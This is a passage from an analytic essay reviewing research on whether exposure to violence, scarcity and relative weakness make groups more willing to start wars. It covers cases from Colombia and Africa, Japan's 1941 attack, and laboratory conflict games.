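| Turkey | Former conscripts | Men who were or were not exposed to the conflict during service | Higher |
| Syria | Young children | Children in Syria and on the Turkish side of the border | Higher |
| Kenya | More than 5,000 young people | Interviews before and after election violence | Lower |
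| Mexico | Residents across the country | Surveys before and during the drug war | Lower |

The Turkish study, *Identifying the Impact of Exposure to Armed Conflict on Individual Preferences*, isolates the effect of exposure better than most studies. Healthy men must do military service, and a lottery decides where, so bold men cannot choose the dangerous postings. The researchers sampled veterans from peaceful parts of the country, which separates the effect of their service from the effect of living in a violent place. Exposure made the men more tolerant of risk, more patient and more likely to start businesses, but had no significant effect on smoking or daily drinking.

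*Risk Preferences and Self-Control Behavior Following War* reports more risk-taking among the Syrian children, although children on two sides of a border may differ in other ways. Horowitz and Stam cite the Burundi result, which comes from Voors and colleagues, and a survey of retired American officers in which those who had been in combat were less sensitive to risk. That fits poorly with Horowitz and Stam's own finding that combat veterans who become leaders are generally no more likely to start disputes. Perhaps combat makes people bolder but also more aware of the harm war does.

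There is also good evidence that violence makes people more cautious. In Kenya, the violence after the 2007 election interrupted a survey already under way, so whether a person answered before or after the crisis depended largely on the interview schedule. *The Impact of Violence on Individual Risk Preferences* (2016) found that risk aversion rose after the crisis. In *Impact of Violent Crime on Risk Aversion*, Brown, Montalva and colleagues followed Mexicans over time and found that risk aversion rose across the whole local population as violent crime increased.

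The villagers in Burundi and the Syrian children became bolder although they were not soldiers, so the results do not fit a simple pattern in which fighting makes soldiers bolder and frightens everyone else. Some of the disagreement may come from the methods, since the Kenyan study used hypothetical gambles while the Turkish and Syrian ones used experimental games. The time between the violence and the interview also varied, and fear may fade faster than whatever makes people bolder.

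The uncertain direction is a bigger problem for a forecaster than a known bias, which could be corrected. Suppose a group has an α of 0.70 before a war, too low for the unarmed attack. A year of fighting drives out its cautious members and makes the rest bolder, raising its α to 0.80. A researcher who tests the group then could blame the war on a risk tolerance that the war itself produced. If groups instead react as people did in Kenya and Mexico, one that was bold enough to attack could test as cautious a year later.

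## Testing the prediction: does scarcity start conflicts?

Researchers rarely have a good measure of how an armed group felt about risk before it attacked, but they can test one of the theory's consequences. In the grain example, the poorer a side is, the less it has to like risk to attack. If real groups differ in how much they like risk, a group that loses resources should become more likely to start a conflict.

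The predicted effect is small. Suppose a flood destroys half of the poor side's 10 units of grain and none of the rich side's 90. The threshold for an unarmed attack falls from 0.79 to 0.77, so the flood changes the decision only for groups whose α lies between those values. A drought that halved both sides' grain would not change the threshold, because peace and war would each yield half as much as before. A shock to a whole country is therefore a poor test of the theory, unless it hurts the likely attacker more than the target or pushes the attacker below what it needs to survive.

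Economists also have three explanations for a link between income and conflict that don't involve a taste for risk. The first is opportunity cost: when wages fall, people give up less by fighting, so armed groups can recruit more cheaply. The second is that a rise in the value of oil or land may give people more to fight over. The third is that a bad economy may leave the government with less money for soldiers and roads, which improves the rebels' chances.

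The opportunity-cost explanation is the hardest to separate from risk-seeking, because both predict that poorer people attack more. McGuirk and Burke (2017), in *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa*, model two farming groups that can each try to seize the other's land. Suppose each group's future harvests are worth 50 units, and the group that attacks first has a 55 percent chance of winning everything. Attacking gains it 0.55 × 50 − 0.45 × 50 = 5 units on average. If fighting means losing a harvest worth 6 units this year, a risk-neutral group does not attack. If crop prices then fall by 30 percent for one year, the lost harvest is worth 4.2 units, and the same group attacks.

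To support the theory about risk, a study would have to show both that attacks rose after a loss of income and that the attackers chose a conflict that was worse for them, on average, than peace.

### Attacking when savings may disappear

The closest laboratory test is in *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans* (De Dreu, Gross and Reddmann, 2022). Groups of three people were paired, with one group as attackers and the other as defenders. In each round, everyone received 20 units of experimental money and could pay any part of it into their own group's pool, but nobody got that money back. If the attackers' pool was larger, the attackers took everything the defenders had kept and shared it equally. Otherwise, people on both sides kept whatever they had not spent.

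In some rounds, any money people kept had a 40 percent chance of disappearing. This risk did not apply to money attackers took from defenders. In the first experiment, 210 participants each played 40 rounds, and the risk was switched on or off separately for attackers and defenders.

| | Attackers' savings safe | Attackers' savings at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average spent on attack, out of 20 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
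| Attacks that succeeded | 39% | 76% |

The difference appeared in the first round, before anyone had lost savings this way. Defenders hardly reacted when their own savings were at risk. Attackers whose savings were at risk won more often but ended up with less money.

People may have attacked more just because peace was worth less. When savings were at risk, a unit that an attacker kept was worth 0.6 units on average. De Dreu and colleagues calculate that risk-neutral players who cared only about their own money would have raised their spending on attack from 5.4 to 10.25 units, an increase of about 4.8. The actual increase was 3.2.

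De Dreu and colleagues nevertheless argue that the players went beyond this calculation, perhaps out of solidarity with their group. They report that attackers spent 2.4 units more than predicted when savings were safe and 3.8 more when savings were at risk. But the printed spending when savings were at risk, 11.0, is only 0.8 above the predicted 10.25, so the figures are inconsistent. If the 0.8 is right, attackers overspent less when their savings were at risk. The success rate when savings were at risk is better evidence for the argument, since it was higher than the 53 percent the calculation predicts.

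The experiment can't show whether the attackers liked risk, because keeping the money was also a gamble. A cautious person might attack to get some money that could not disappear.

A second experiment, with 252 people, gives better evidence of solidarity. In half of the attacking groups, every member had a 40 percent chance of losing their savings. In the other half, the three members faced risks of 20, 40 and 60 percent. The unequal groups attacked more. Even their safest members spent more on attack than people in the equal groups, who faced twice the risk, so a forecast based only on each person's own losses would have missed this.

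De Dreu and colleagues also looked at more than 1,400 disputes over the last two centuries in which one state wanted to change the status quo and the other did not. In the ten years before a dispute, economic growth and temperatures had varied more in the state that wanted change. This comparison leaves out pairs of states that stayed at peace, so it can't show that instability makes disputes more likely. A booming economy can also be unstable, so instability doesn't necessarily mean scarcity. Temperatures tend to vary more from year to year far from the equator, so the temperature result may partly reflect where the aggressive states were.

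### Running down a shared resource

People may also cause scarcity because they expect a conflict. Sekeris showed this in a 2014 model of a shared resource, such as a fishery. Users normally have a reason to take only a little, because if one takes too much, the others can punish them by doing the same. But if everyone expects to fight over the last of the fish, this threat no longer deters them, because the sharing will end anyway. Each user then has a reason to take as much as possible from the start.

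*Can Violence Harm Cooperation?* (De Luca, Sekeris and Spengler, 2018) reports a test of the idea with 116 students at the University of York. Pairs of students shared a pool of 40 points, and whatever they left in it grew by 30 percent each round. Each student could take 15 percent of the pool, take about 23 percent, or force an equal split of what was left. The researchers called the forced split "chance" to avoid suggesting violence.

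For half of the students, a forced split always destroyed 60 percent of the pool, so it was never worthwhile. For the other half, the loss shrank with the pool, from 60 percent of a full pool to 20 percent at 30 points and nothing once the pool had fallen to 25. In theory, these students should have forced a split when the pool fell below about 29 points, which could happen after a single round of heavy use.

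Students took the smaller amount 23 percent of the time when a split was always costly, and about half as often when it became cheap. The gap was nearly as large in the first two rounds, when few students had forced a split. This fits the idea that students in the group where splits became cheap used up the pool faster because they expected a split later.

De Luca and colleagues made splitting less destructive as the pool shrank, so their experiment does not show that scarcity itself makes people violent. The split was also not a gamble, because the students knew how much it would destroy and that they would each get half of the rest. The experiment does show why a correlation between scarcity and conflict can mislead. A village may overfish because it expects a war, and an observer who sees the empty lake before the first attack may conclude that hunger caused the war.

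### Rain and civil war

The same problem affects studies of national economies, because investors and farmers may cut back when they see a war coming. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, tried to solve it by using rainfall, which affects the economy but is not affected by conflict. Dry years hurt economies in sub-Saharan Africa because farmers in the median country irrigate only 1 percent of the cropland. They estimated how much rainfall changed economic growth in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999, then used only the part of growth due to rainfall to explain conflict.

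Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004) found that a five-percentage-point drop in economic growth raised the chance of civil conflict in the following year by over 12 percentage points. For comparison, the countries they studied had a civil conflict under way in 27 percent of years, on average. The effect was not significantly different in richer, more democratic or more ethnically diverse countries.

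Most of those conflict years belonged to conflicts that had already begun, so the main result is about whether a country is in conflict rather than whether someone starts one. Miguel and colleagues also point out that their findings fit two explanations, that fighters are cheap to recruit and that governments are weak.

Ciccone (2011), in a comment also titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, objected to measuring rainfall by its change from the previous year. Suppose a country normally gets 1,000 millimeters of rain, got 1,200 two years ago and got 1,000 last year. Rainfall fell by 17 percent last year, but only to its normal level. Ciccone found that the original result came from conflicts two years after unusually wet years, rather than conflicts just after dry years, and found no relationship between rainfall and conflict in the latest data available at the time.

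Miguel and Satyanath (2010), in *Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth and Civil Conflict*, had already replied to an earlier draft of this criticism, blaming its results on faulty code, outdated conflict data and a questionable statistical method. But McGuirk and Burke, citing later work from both sides, write that the rainfall method no longer gives the original result with updated data. The 12-point figure is probably too unreliable for forecasting.

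In *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (2013), Hsiang, Burke and Miguel combined 60 studies covering much more than African rainfall. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation shift toward hotter weather or more extreme rainfall raised conflict between groups by 14 percent and violence between individuals by 4 percent. Other researchers have disputed how they chose and combined the studies. Even if the estimates are right, they are only indirect evidence about scarcity, because hot weather may make people more aggressive without making them poorer.

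### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Researchers can also use world prices to find changes in income that a local conflict did not cause. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2009) compares more than 900 Colombian municipalities from 1988 to 2005, during a long war between the government, left-wing guerrillas and right-wing paramilitaries. Coffee takes a lot of labor to produce, so a fall in its price should reduce wages and make recruitment cheaper. Oil takes little labor, so a rise in its price should mostly increase what armed groups can steal.

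Violence followed this pattern. In the 2013 published version, Dube and Vargas estimate that the 68 percent fall in coffee prices from 1997 to 2003 led to 18 percent more guerrilla attacks and 31 percent more paramilitary attacks in the average coffee-growing municipality, relative to places without coffee. Wages and working hours also fell more in areas that grew more coffee. When oil prices rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks rose by an additional 14 percent in the average oil-producing municipality. Local governments there also received more oil revenue, and armed groups kidnapped more politicians and community leaders.

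Dube and Vargas checked whether reduced government activity in coffee areas explained the violence. In their 2009 draft, government attacks rose after both the coffee shock and the oil shock, which does not fit that explanation. Satellite images also showed no extra planting of coca, the raw material for cocaine, in coffee areas after the coffee price fell, so the violence probably did not come from farmers switching to the drug trade.

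A coffee picker may have joined an armed group for the pay rather than the gamble. Dube and Vargas cite reports that paramilitary groups paid regular wages above the official minimum, so joining one could give someone who had lost farm work a steadier income, although at a much greater risk of death. Commanders decided whether to attack, and their own incomes may have changed very differently. The war had begun in the 1960s, so these results are about how much fighting took place, not who started the war.

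### New wars and old ones

The evidence is weaker for new wars. Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, found that changes in export prices had no effect on whether a new conflict began, even when the changes were large and the country was at high risk. Higher prices were weakly associated with shorter and less deadly wars. In a 2011 version of the paper, they called the evidence for every mechanism weak at best and argued that errors and publication bias had probably distorted the research.

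Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, searched more than 3,300 records and found 46 natural experiments on world prices and armed conflict, 37 of which they could put on a common scale. Higher prices had no effect on average, because different goods had opposite effects. Higher farm prices reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil, or for minerals that people can dig up by hand, increased it. Higher prices for minerals from commercial mines had no clear effect, although only four estimates covered them.

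The estimated effect of farm prices on conflict varies from place to place. When Blair and colleagues calculated the average effect within the studies, they found that higher prices clearly reduced conflict. When they allowed the true effect to differ between settings, which is more useful for predicting the effect somewhere new, the estimate shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the variation makes sense. Higher banana prices, for instance, worsened conflict where large plantations grew the fruit but not where small farms did. Blair and colleagues also combined results on the start, continuation and intensity of conflicts, so their average does not show whether low farm prices start wars.

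Newer evidence suggests that scarcity may start conflicts. *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone 2025) reanalyzed Bazzi and Blattman's data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. A one-standard-deviation rise in farm prices over three years lowered the yearly chance that a civil war began by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, or about 30 percent of the average risk. In sub-Saharan Africa after 1980, the same rise lowered the chance by about 1.6 points, compared with an average risk of 2.6 percent.

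The disagreement comes from how researchers calculate a country's average export price. Bazzi and Blattman updated the weight on each crop as its share of exports changed. Suppose coffee and cotton each make up half the value of a country's exports, and coffee has the higher listed price. If fighting near the coffee farms cuts coffee's share to 40 percent, the average falls, even though neither price has changed. Ciccone fixed the weights so only prices could move the average.

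Fixed weights are the better choice for studying the effect of prices, but they change the result less than it first appears. In the African data after 1980, the estimate is −0.098 with fixed weights and −0.042 with changing ones, with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.03. Both estimates are negative, which suggests that higher farm prices prevent wars, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. Most of Ciccone's main results also have p-values between 0.03 and 0.10, so they are only suggestive. Civil wars this large, with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, begin so rarely that even 50 years of data leave a lot of uncertainty.

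These records also don't show which side attacked first. A war enters the data when fighting between a government and another armed party kills enough people. If farm prices fall and a war begins, the rebels may have attacked because they were poor, or the government may have attacked before the rebels could recruit.

### Cheap recruits or weak governments?

McGuirk and Burke compared places under the same government at the same time to separate the effect of cheap recruitment from that of weak government. They divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometers wide and looked at fighting from 1989 to 2010. When food prices rise, farmers get richer and people who have to buy food get poorer. If grain prices affected conflict only by strengthening or weakening the national government, fighting should change in the same direction where people grow food and where they buy it.

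When the prices of the crops grown in a map square rose by one standard deviation, the chance of battles over territory there fell by about 15 percent. In squares where nobody grew crops, these battles became more common as food prices rose. McGuirk and Burke estimate that the food price spike of 2004 to 2008 reduced such battles by 13 percent through its effect on producers and increased them by 19 percent through its effect on consumers. A forecast that higher crop prices always reduce fighting would therefore have got the overall effect wrong.

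The consumer result is less certain because it is usually not statistically significant once McGuirk and Burke account for events that affected all of Africa in a given year. Their comparison also can't fully rule out that local governments grow stronger when nearby farms do well. Still, weak national government seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

In food-growing areas, a one-standard-deviation rise in food prices increased riots and violence against civilians by 17 percent, even as battles over territory became less common. Higher prices gave farmers less reason to fight for land but gave people who had to buy food more reason to steal it. Surveys of over 65,000 Africans support this finding, since commercial farmers in food-growing areas reported more theft and violence when prices were high. Areas that grew crops such as coffee or cotton, which don't feed the local population,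 showed no such increase in riots and violence against civilians.

McGuirk and Burke used these results to project conflict from 2010 to 2050. They expect rising food prices to increase battles over territory by 10 percent and violence over food by 30 percent, and they attribute more than half of the total increase to climate change. The projection assumes that people in 2050 will respond to prices as they did around 2000, which seems doubtful if fewer of them farm.

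The next table sets out what each explanation predicts when it acts alone. The last row gives the findings from Colombia and Africa.

| Explanation | Crop prices fall in farming areas | Oil prices rise in oil areas | Food prices rise where people buy food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting costs less in lost income | More conflict | Little change | More conflict |
| There is more to seize | Less conflict | More conflict | Little change |
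| The government is weaker or stronger | More conflict | Less conflict | Less conflict, if the country exports food |
| Poorer or more tempted groups need less taste for risk | More conflict | More conflict | More conflict |
| Findings | More conflict | More conflict | Probably more conflict |

A taste for risk fits all three columns, but this is not strong evidence for it, because a risk-neutral person who weighs lost wages against possible loot would also fight more in all three cases. The fall in Colombian wages is direct evidence of something like this trade-off. None of these studies measured whether the fighters, or the commanders who sent them, expected to do worse on average than they would have in peace.

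### Disasters, foragers and farmers

Anthropologists have looked for the same link in societies without wages or export prices. In *Resource Unpredictability, Mistrust, and War* (1992), Ember and Ember compared mostly preindustrial societies from around the world. Societies that had lost food to unpredictable disasters, such as droughts or plagues of insects, went to war more often. Regular, predictable shortages did not seem to have this effect. Ember and Ember concluded that people fight partly out of fear, taking resources from others to protect themselves against the next disaster.

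This fits the experiment in which people attacked more when their savings might disappear. A risk-averse group might seize a second valley as insurance in case its own crops fail, so the pattern does not suggest a liking for risk.

In the archaeological evidence, the link between scarcity and violence depends on how people got their food. *Subsistence strategy mediates ecological drivers of human violence* (McCool, Vernon and colleagues, 2022) compared 53 societies, using satellite measurements of plant growth to estimate how rich each environment was and how evenly its resources were spread. Farmers were more violent in poor, patchy environments, as the scarcity theory predicts, but foragers were more violent in rich environments with evenly spread resources.

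McCool and colleagues suggest that farmers fight over land and stores they can keep, while foragers, who can't carry much away, fight for status, allies and mates. A forager group needs food to spare before it can spend time on such fights. If this is right, a food shortage should make some societies more peaceful. A forecaster should then ask whether the likely attacker could store and use what it captured.

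The contrast may also come from the data, because McCool and colleagues measured violence among farmers by the share of skeletons with wounds, but among foragers by ethnographers' counts of violent deaths. They argue that this affects only the overall levels of violence and not how violence changes with the environment. A 2016 study of hunter-gatherers in central California by Allen and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. It also used skeletons, and found more wounds from sharp weapons, such as arrows, where the land was less productive. These foragers therefore followed the pattern that McCool and colleagues found for farmers. But they stored large amounts of acorns, so the explanation about storage could still be right.

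A skeleton with an arrow wound shows that someone attacked, but it usually doesn't show who attacked or whether they were the hungrier side. A rich village that suffered many raids could leave a cemetery similar to that of a poor village that launched many raids and lost.

### How a study could isolate risk attitude

None of these studies measured people's attitude to risk before a loss of resources and then checked whether those more willing to take risks were more likely to attack. Some theories of group conflict leave out risk attitude. For example, De Dreu and Triki (2022), in *Intergroup conflict*, list five factors that determine whether an individual joins a fight: material gain, status, concern for one's own group, feelings about the other group, and the threat that group poses.

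Researchers could run the missing test in a laboratory with the numbers from the grain example. They would first measure each person's α with simple bets. They would then give some people 10 units and a rival 90, and offer an attack with a 10 percent chance of leaving the attacker with 24 units and a 90 percent chance of leaving them with 4. Others would get 1 unit and face a rival with 99, and their attack would have a 1 percent chance of leaving them with 20.4 units and a 99 percent chance of leaving them with 0.4. A risk-neutral person who understood the odds and cared only about the units would refuse both attacks.

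If people value gambles by expectiles, only those with an α between about 0.75 and 0.79 should attack when they are poor but not when they are richer. Everyone above that range should attack in both cases, and everyone below it in neither. If people in the range made up 5 percent of the population, and 10 percent of people attacked in the richer case, researchers would need nearly 700 people in each case for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. De Dreu and colleagues' two experiments had only 462 people combined. The test would need far fewer people if researchers measured α first and recruited mainly those in or near the range.

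A field study would be harder but more useful to a forecaster. Researchers could run the same lottery games every year with people in coffee-growing villages and wait for the price of coffee to fall. If the villagers who then joined armed groups were mostly those who had accepted bad bets in the earlier games, risk attitude would explain part of the decision to join that lost wages do not.

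## Testing the prediction: does the weaker side start?

The theory also predicts which side attacks. In the grain example, where one side has 10 units and the other has 90, only the side with 10 has a reason to attack. To test this on real conflicts, researchers have to know who attacked and how strong each side was at the time.

### Who counts as the initiator

The Correlates of War project defines the initiator as the state whose forces make the first attack in strength on an opponent's army or territory. By that rule, Israel initiated the Six-Day War in June 1967 because its air force struck first. But Egypt had already closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and moved troops into the Sinai, so an analyst who asks which side first broke the existing arrangement could name Egypt. The theory is about deviations from peace, but it does not specify whether a blockade still counts as peace.

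Whether the weaker side starts a war also depends on where one war ends and another begins. Germany declared war on the United States on December 11, 1941, four days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany had no duty to join in, since Japan was the attacker. The German economy was 43 percent the size of the American one in 1938, and the Japanese economy was 23 percent in 1940. If the wars against the United States count separately, two weaker states attacked a much stronger one, but if they were part of a single war that began with the invasion of Poland, a strong state attacked a weak one.

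### Relative strength in wars between states

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski wrote in 1968 that the weaker side had "almost without exception" started the major wars of the twentieth century. Research on pairs of states seems to contradict this. Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), which covers 1816 to 1965, found that war was less likely to begin between two states when one was overwhelmingly stronger.

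Both can be true, because Organski's weaker sides were great powers. A state with 43 percent of its rival's wealth is much closer to parity than the side with 10 units facing 90. Bremer's result suggests that wars between states are unusually rare when the gap is that wide. An armed neighbor may deter very weak states, or they may give way when it makes a demand.

States that start wars tend to win them. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, in *Democracies at War* (2002), found that democracies won about 93 percent of the wars they started between 1816 and the late 1980s, and dictatorships about 60 percent. If most attackers had only a one-in-ten chance of winning, these figures would be far lower. But the averages combine strong and weak attackers, so they don't show what happens when only the weaker side attacks.

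T. V. Paul's *Asymmetric Conflicts* (1994) is about exactly those wars. Its six cases are Japan against Russia in 1904, Japan against the United States in 1941, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, Pakistan against India in 1965, Egypt against Israel in 1973 and Argentina against Britain in 1982. Only Japan's war of 1904 ended in a clear military victory for the attacker. Paul picked wars in which the weaker side attacked, so the cases can show how such attacks come about but not how often they happen. (China is also a coding problem, because a dataset that treats the Korean War as a single war begins it with North Korea's invasion.)

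Paul argues that weaker states attack when they have a strategy for a short war with limited aims, suitable offensive weapons, support from a great power, or leaders whose hold on power is insecure. Egypt in 1973 wanted to get its army across the Suez Canal and hold some ground there, which it could hope to do without conquering Israel. An attacker's share of the two sides' wealth can therefore be a very poor guide to its chance of getting what it wants. A forecaster who puts that chance at 10 percent because the attacker has 10 percent of the wealth will consider the attack a reckless gamble, even though the attacker thought it was a fair one.

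### Japan in 1941

Writers on this subject discuss Japan more often than any other case. Its economy had grown from 15 percent of the size of the American economy in 1929 to 23 percent in 1940, but it had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought much of its oil from the United States. On July 2, 1941, the Japanese leadership decided to advance into Southeast Asia, where there was oil. In Monteiro and Debs's account, the advance began on July 24 and the United States answered the next day with a complete oil embargo. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7.

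Japan's leaders did not expect an easy war. Prime Minister Konoye said that the possibility of war with Britain and America would not deter the government from its plans. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told Konoye in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. In September 1941, Admiral Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly decline without an operation that was dangerous but might save him. None of them estimated the odds as a percentage, but their doubts are hard to reconcile with the view, which Monteiro and Debs attribute to several other scholars, that excessive optimism caused the war.

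Japan may have gambled to avoid a sure loss. The United States wanted Japanese troops out of China, and Japan's leaders may have seen withdrawal as losing something already theirs. In the grain example, however, a side that felt such a loss was only slightly more willing to attack under prospect theory than a risk-neutral side was.

The prospect of a bad peace explains much more of Japan's decision to attack than a love of gambling does. Suppose defeat is worth 0 to Japan's leaders, peace on American terms 20 and victory 100. A risk-neutral government then attacks if its chance of winning is above 20 percent. If the embargo lowers the value of peace to 10, the threshold falls to 10 percent. Nagano's comparison of war to a dangerous operation fits this explanation better, since people who dislike risk also agree to such operations when they expect to die without one.

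Monteiro and Debs explain why peace might be especially bad for a weak state. In their model, a weaker "challenger" invests in production, and a stronger "hegemon" can then demand part of the output, for instance through tariffs or sanctions. The challenger's only defense is the threat of war, so the weaker it is, the less it can keep. Expecting this, it invests too little. This makes peace wasteful, and the two sides can be better off in total if they fight and the winner invests properly afterward.

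Suppose, using numbers chosen for illustration and not taken from Monteiro and Debs, that an investment of I units produces 20√I units. The best investment is 100, which produces 200, a net gain of 100. A challenger invests only until the extra output from one more unit, multiplied by its chance of winning, falls to one unit. With a 20 percent chance of winning, it invests 4 and produces 40, a net gain of 36. With a 50 percent chance, it invests 25 and produces 100, a net gain of 75.

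Suppose there are two such periods, which count equally, and that the two sides together lose 20 units in each period if they fight. They decide whether to fight after the first period's investment has been made.

| Challenger's chance of winning | Total from peace | Total from war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 + 36 = 76 | 40 + 100 − 40 = 100 | War |
| 50% | 100 + 75 = 175 | 100 + 100 − 40 = 160 | Peace |

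War breaks out if the challenger's chance of winning is below about 37 percent. Both sides are risk-neutral, and they fight because the challenger is weak. They fight even though the challenger's power is growing. This helps explain Japan's case, since standard models predict that a rising state will wait. The danger of war should be greatest where a strong state can cut off supplies to one particular country that has no large sphere of influence of its own. International trade rules reduce the danger if they make it costly for the strong state to single a country out.

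The model has two weaknesses as an account of Pearl Harbor. A forecaster could use it to say that Japan and the United States would probably fight, but not that Japan would strike first, because in the model either side may declare war once no deal satisfies both. It also assumes that the winner gets everything from then on, whereas Japan's leaders hoped at best for a negotiated peace that would leave American economic power intact.

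The remaining explanation is Powell's commitment problem, in which a side fights because its odds are about to get worse. Japan's economy had been growing for years, but after July 1941 its oil reserves were running down while the United States was building a much larger navy. Suppose Japan's chance of success was 40 percent in 1941 and would be 10 percent two years later, and that war would destroy a fifth of what was at stake. Waiting would then reduce what Japan could expect to gain by fighting by 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 percent of the stakes. This is more than the 20 percent that war destroys, so by Powell's condition Japan attacks at once. The United States could have offered better terms, but it could not easily have convinced Japan that it would keep to them once Japan was out of oil.

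On all three readings, Japan would have been less likely to attack if it had a secure supply of oil, so we can't use the timing of the embargo to decide which is right. To show that a taste for risk was necessary, a historian would need evidence that Japan's leaders thought war was worse on average than accepting the American terms. The leaders' doubts about winning are on record, but they also seem to have thought the terms ruinous. Japan is therefore a good example of a weaker side that attacked, but this evidence doesn't show that its leaders were risk-seeking.

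### Unequal groups and oil near borders

Most armed conflicts now take place within states, where the inequality is between a group and the rest of the country. In *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (2011), Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch combined maps of where ethnic groups live with estimates of local wealth. They found that in very unequal countries, groups much poorer or much richer than the national average were more likely to fight the government than groups near the average. Groups shut out of political power were also more likely to rebel.

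The grain example predicts the result for poor groups but not the result for rich groups. A rich region may rebel because it pays more to the capital than it gets back, a motive that the example leaves out. Political exclusion could also explain the result for poor groups, because a group with no say in government has less reason to trust a peaceful settlement. A rich group in a poor country can still be far weaker than the government it fights, so wealth and strength need separate measures.

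In conflicts between states, the location of wealth can matter as much as its size. Caselli, Morelli and Rohner measured how far oil fields lie from borders in *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (2015). They found that since the Second World War, conflict between two countries has been more likely when one of them has oil, and more likely still when the oil is close to the border. If both have oil, conflict is more likely when one country's fields are much closer to the border than the other's.

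In terms of the grain example, oil near a border is less secure, and a neighbor can take it without winning a war. The neighbor therefore has a reason to attack whether it is weaker or stronger. A forecaster who knows only that one country is nine times richer should find out how much of that wealth an attacker could seize.

### Unequal players in the laboratory

Experimenters can set each side's resources exactly, which avoids disputes about how to measure strength. The most direct test is *Peace in an unequal world* (Baier, Seelos and Rittmannsberger, 2024), which uses Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model and has players decide separately whether to start a conflict and how much to arm. Inequality led to more conflict and more arms, as the model predicts. But unarmed peace was rare even between equals, and many players armed and still kept the peace, although the model assumes that arms are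 wasted in peace. The higher rate of conflict in unequal pairs doesn't show that the poorer player started it, since a richer player who expects an attack may also declare war.

In other experiments, the effect of inequality depended on how the players bargained. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017) gave players unequal chances of winning a fight. When the players received a fixed settlement proposal from outside, unequal pairs fought no more often than equal ones. When the players made their own demands, unequal pairs fought more, which Herbst and colleagues attribute to uncertainty about what the other player would do.

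An experiment with 144 students at the University of Virginia found little effect of unequal strength even though players made their own demands. One player began with $3 of a $10 total and the other with $7. The poorer player made a demand. The richer player could accept it or make a counteroffer, which shrank the total to $9. If the poorer player refused the counteroffer, they fought over the $9 at a cost of $2 each. Both knew the poorer player's chance of winning, which was 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent.

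Two risk-neutral players who reasoned perfectly would never fight, but about a quarter of the pairs did, and lopsided odds made no clear difference to the rate. With a 20 percent chance of winning, a fight was worth 0.2 × $9 − $2 = −$0.20 on average, and the weaker player should have demanded only $1. The weaker players demanded more than the theory predicted, which looks very much like a taste for long odds. But a model in which risk-neutral players sometimes make mistakes, and make those that lose less money more often, produced similarly high demands and about as much fighting as was observed.

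Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, measured attitudes to risk directly. Their experiment had 107 students play 12 rounds each. In some pairs both players had 5 units, and in others one had 7 and the other had 3. Players put some units into "defense" and the rest into a shared pool, which gained one extra unit. They then demanded shares of the pool. If the demands exceeded the pool, either player could give way. If neither did, a draw weighted by the units each had put into defense decided who won the whole pool.

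In the version where each side's chance of winning equaled its share of total defense spending, two risk-neutral players should each spend 3 units, refuse to compromise and fight over a pool of 5. This applies even in unequal pairs, where the poorer player has only 3 units and should spend them all. The poorer players actually spent 2.1 units on average and the richer ones 4.4, which gives the poorer player about a one-in-three chance of winning instead of an even one. Hirshleifer's paradox of power therefore held only in part.

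Across all versions of the game, 40 percent of rounds ended without a fight, although none were predicted to. In 51 percent of these settlements, the players' demands added up to no more than the pool. In another 23 percent, one player accepted less than they would have got on average by fighting, and in the remaining 26 percent, one player backed down but still got more than that average.

The prediction of zero is fragile because it depends on the rule that players could demand only whole units. In a pool of 5 with even odds, a fight is worth 2.5 to each player, but a player who gives way to a demand of 3 gets 2. If players could have split units, each could have taken 2.5, the same as the value of fighting. Even with whole units, a player with an α below 0.4 would prefer a certain 2 to a fight, so fairly ordinary caution could explain much of the compromise. Yet players who chose the safe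 option more often in a separate lottery game did not bargain differently from the others. Clarke and Sopher suggest that generosity may also have contributed, but they could not separate its effect from that of caution.

The poorer players may have been more willing to fight. The richer players demanded less than predicted 25 to 28 percent of the time, depending on the version of the game, while the poorer players did so only 11 to 18 percent of the time. But the poorer players' predicted demands were often already small, which left them less room to go lower.

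An earlier experiment by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) varied how decisive fighting was. As Clarke and Sopher describe it, players fought harder when superior force counted for more, but less hard than the theory predicted. Players chose how to divide resources between production and fighting, so the experiment is evidence about effort, not about who attacks.

In several other games, the rules determine who can attack. In an arms-race experiment, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) let only the player with more weapons strike, so the initiator is always the better-armed side. Peace lasted better when the players' power was balanced. In attacker-defender games, such as the one De Dreu and colleagues used to study savings at risk, the experimenters assign the roles. These games can show when an attacker tries harder, but a weaker player cannot choose to become the attacker.

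*Parity Promotes Peace* even predicts that the stronger side will be the one to choose conflict. Players can agree to settle a dispute with a random device instead of fighting. A player with an 80 percent chance of winning has little reason to accept a fair coin toss, so very unequal pairs should fight because the stronger player refuses. In the experiment, the device reduced conflict, especially between players of similar strength. Inequality can therefore lead to a fight in at least two ways, through an attack by the poor side or a refusal by the strong side, and the peaceful alternative available affects which is more likely.

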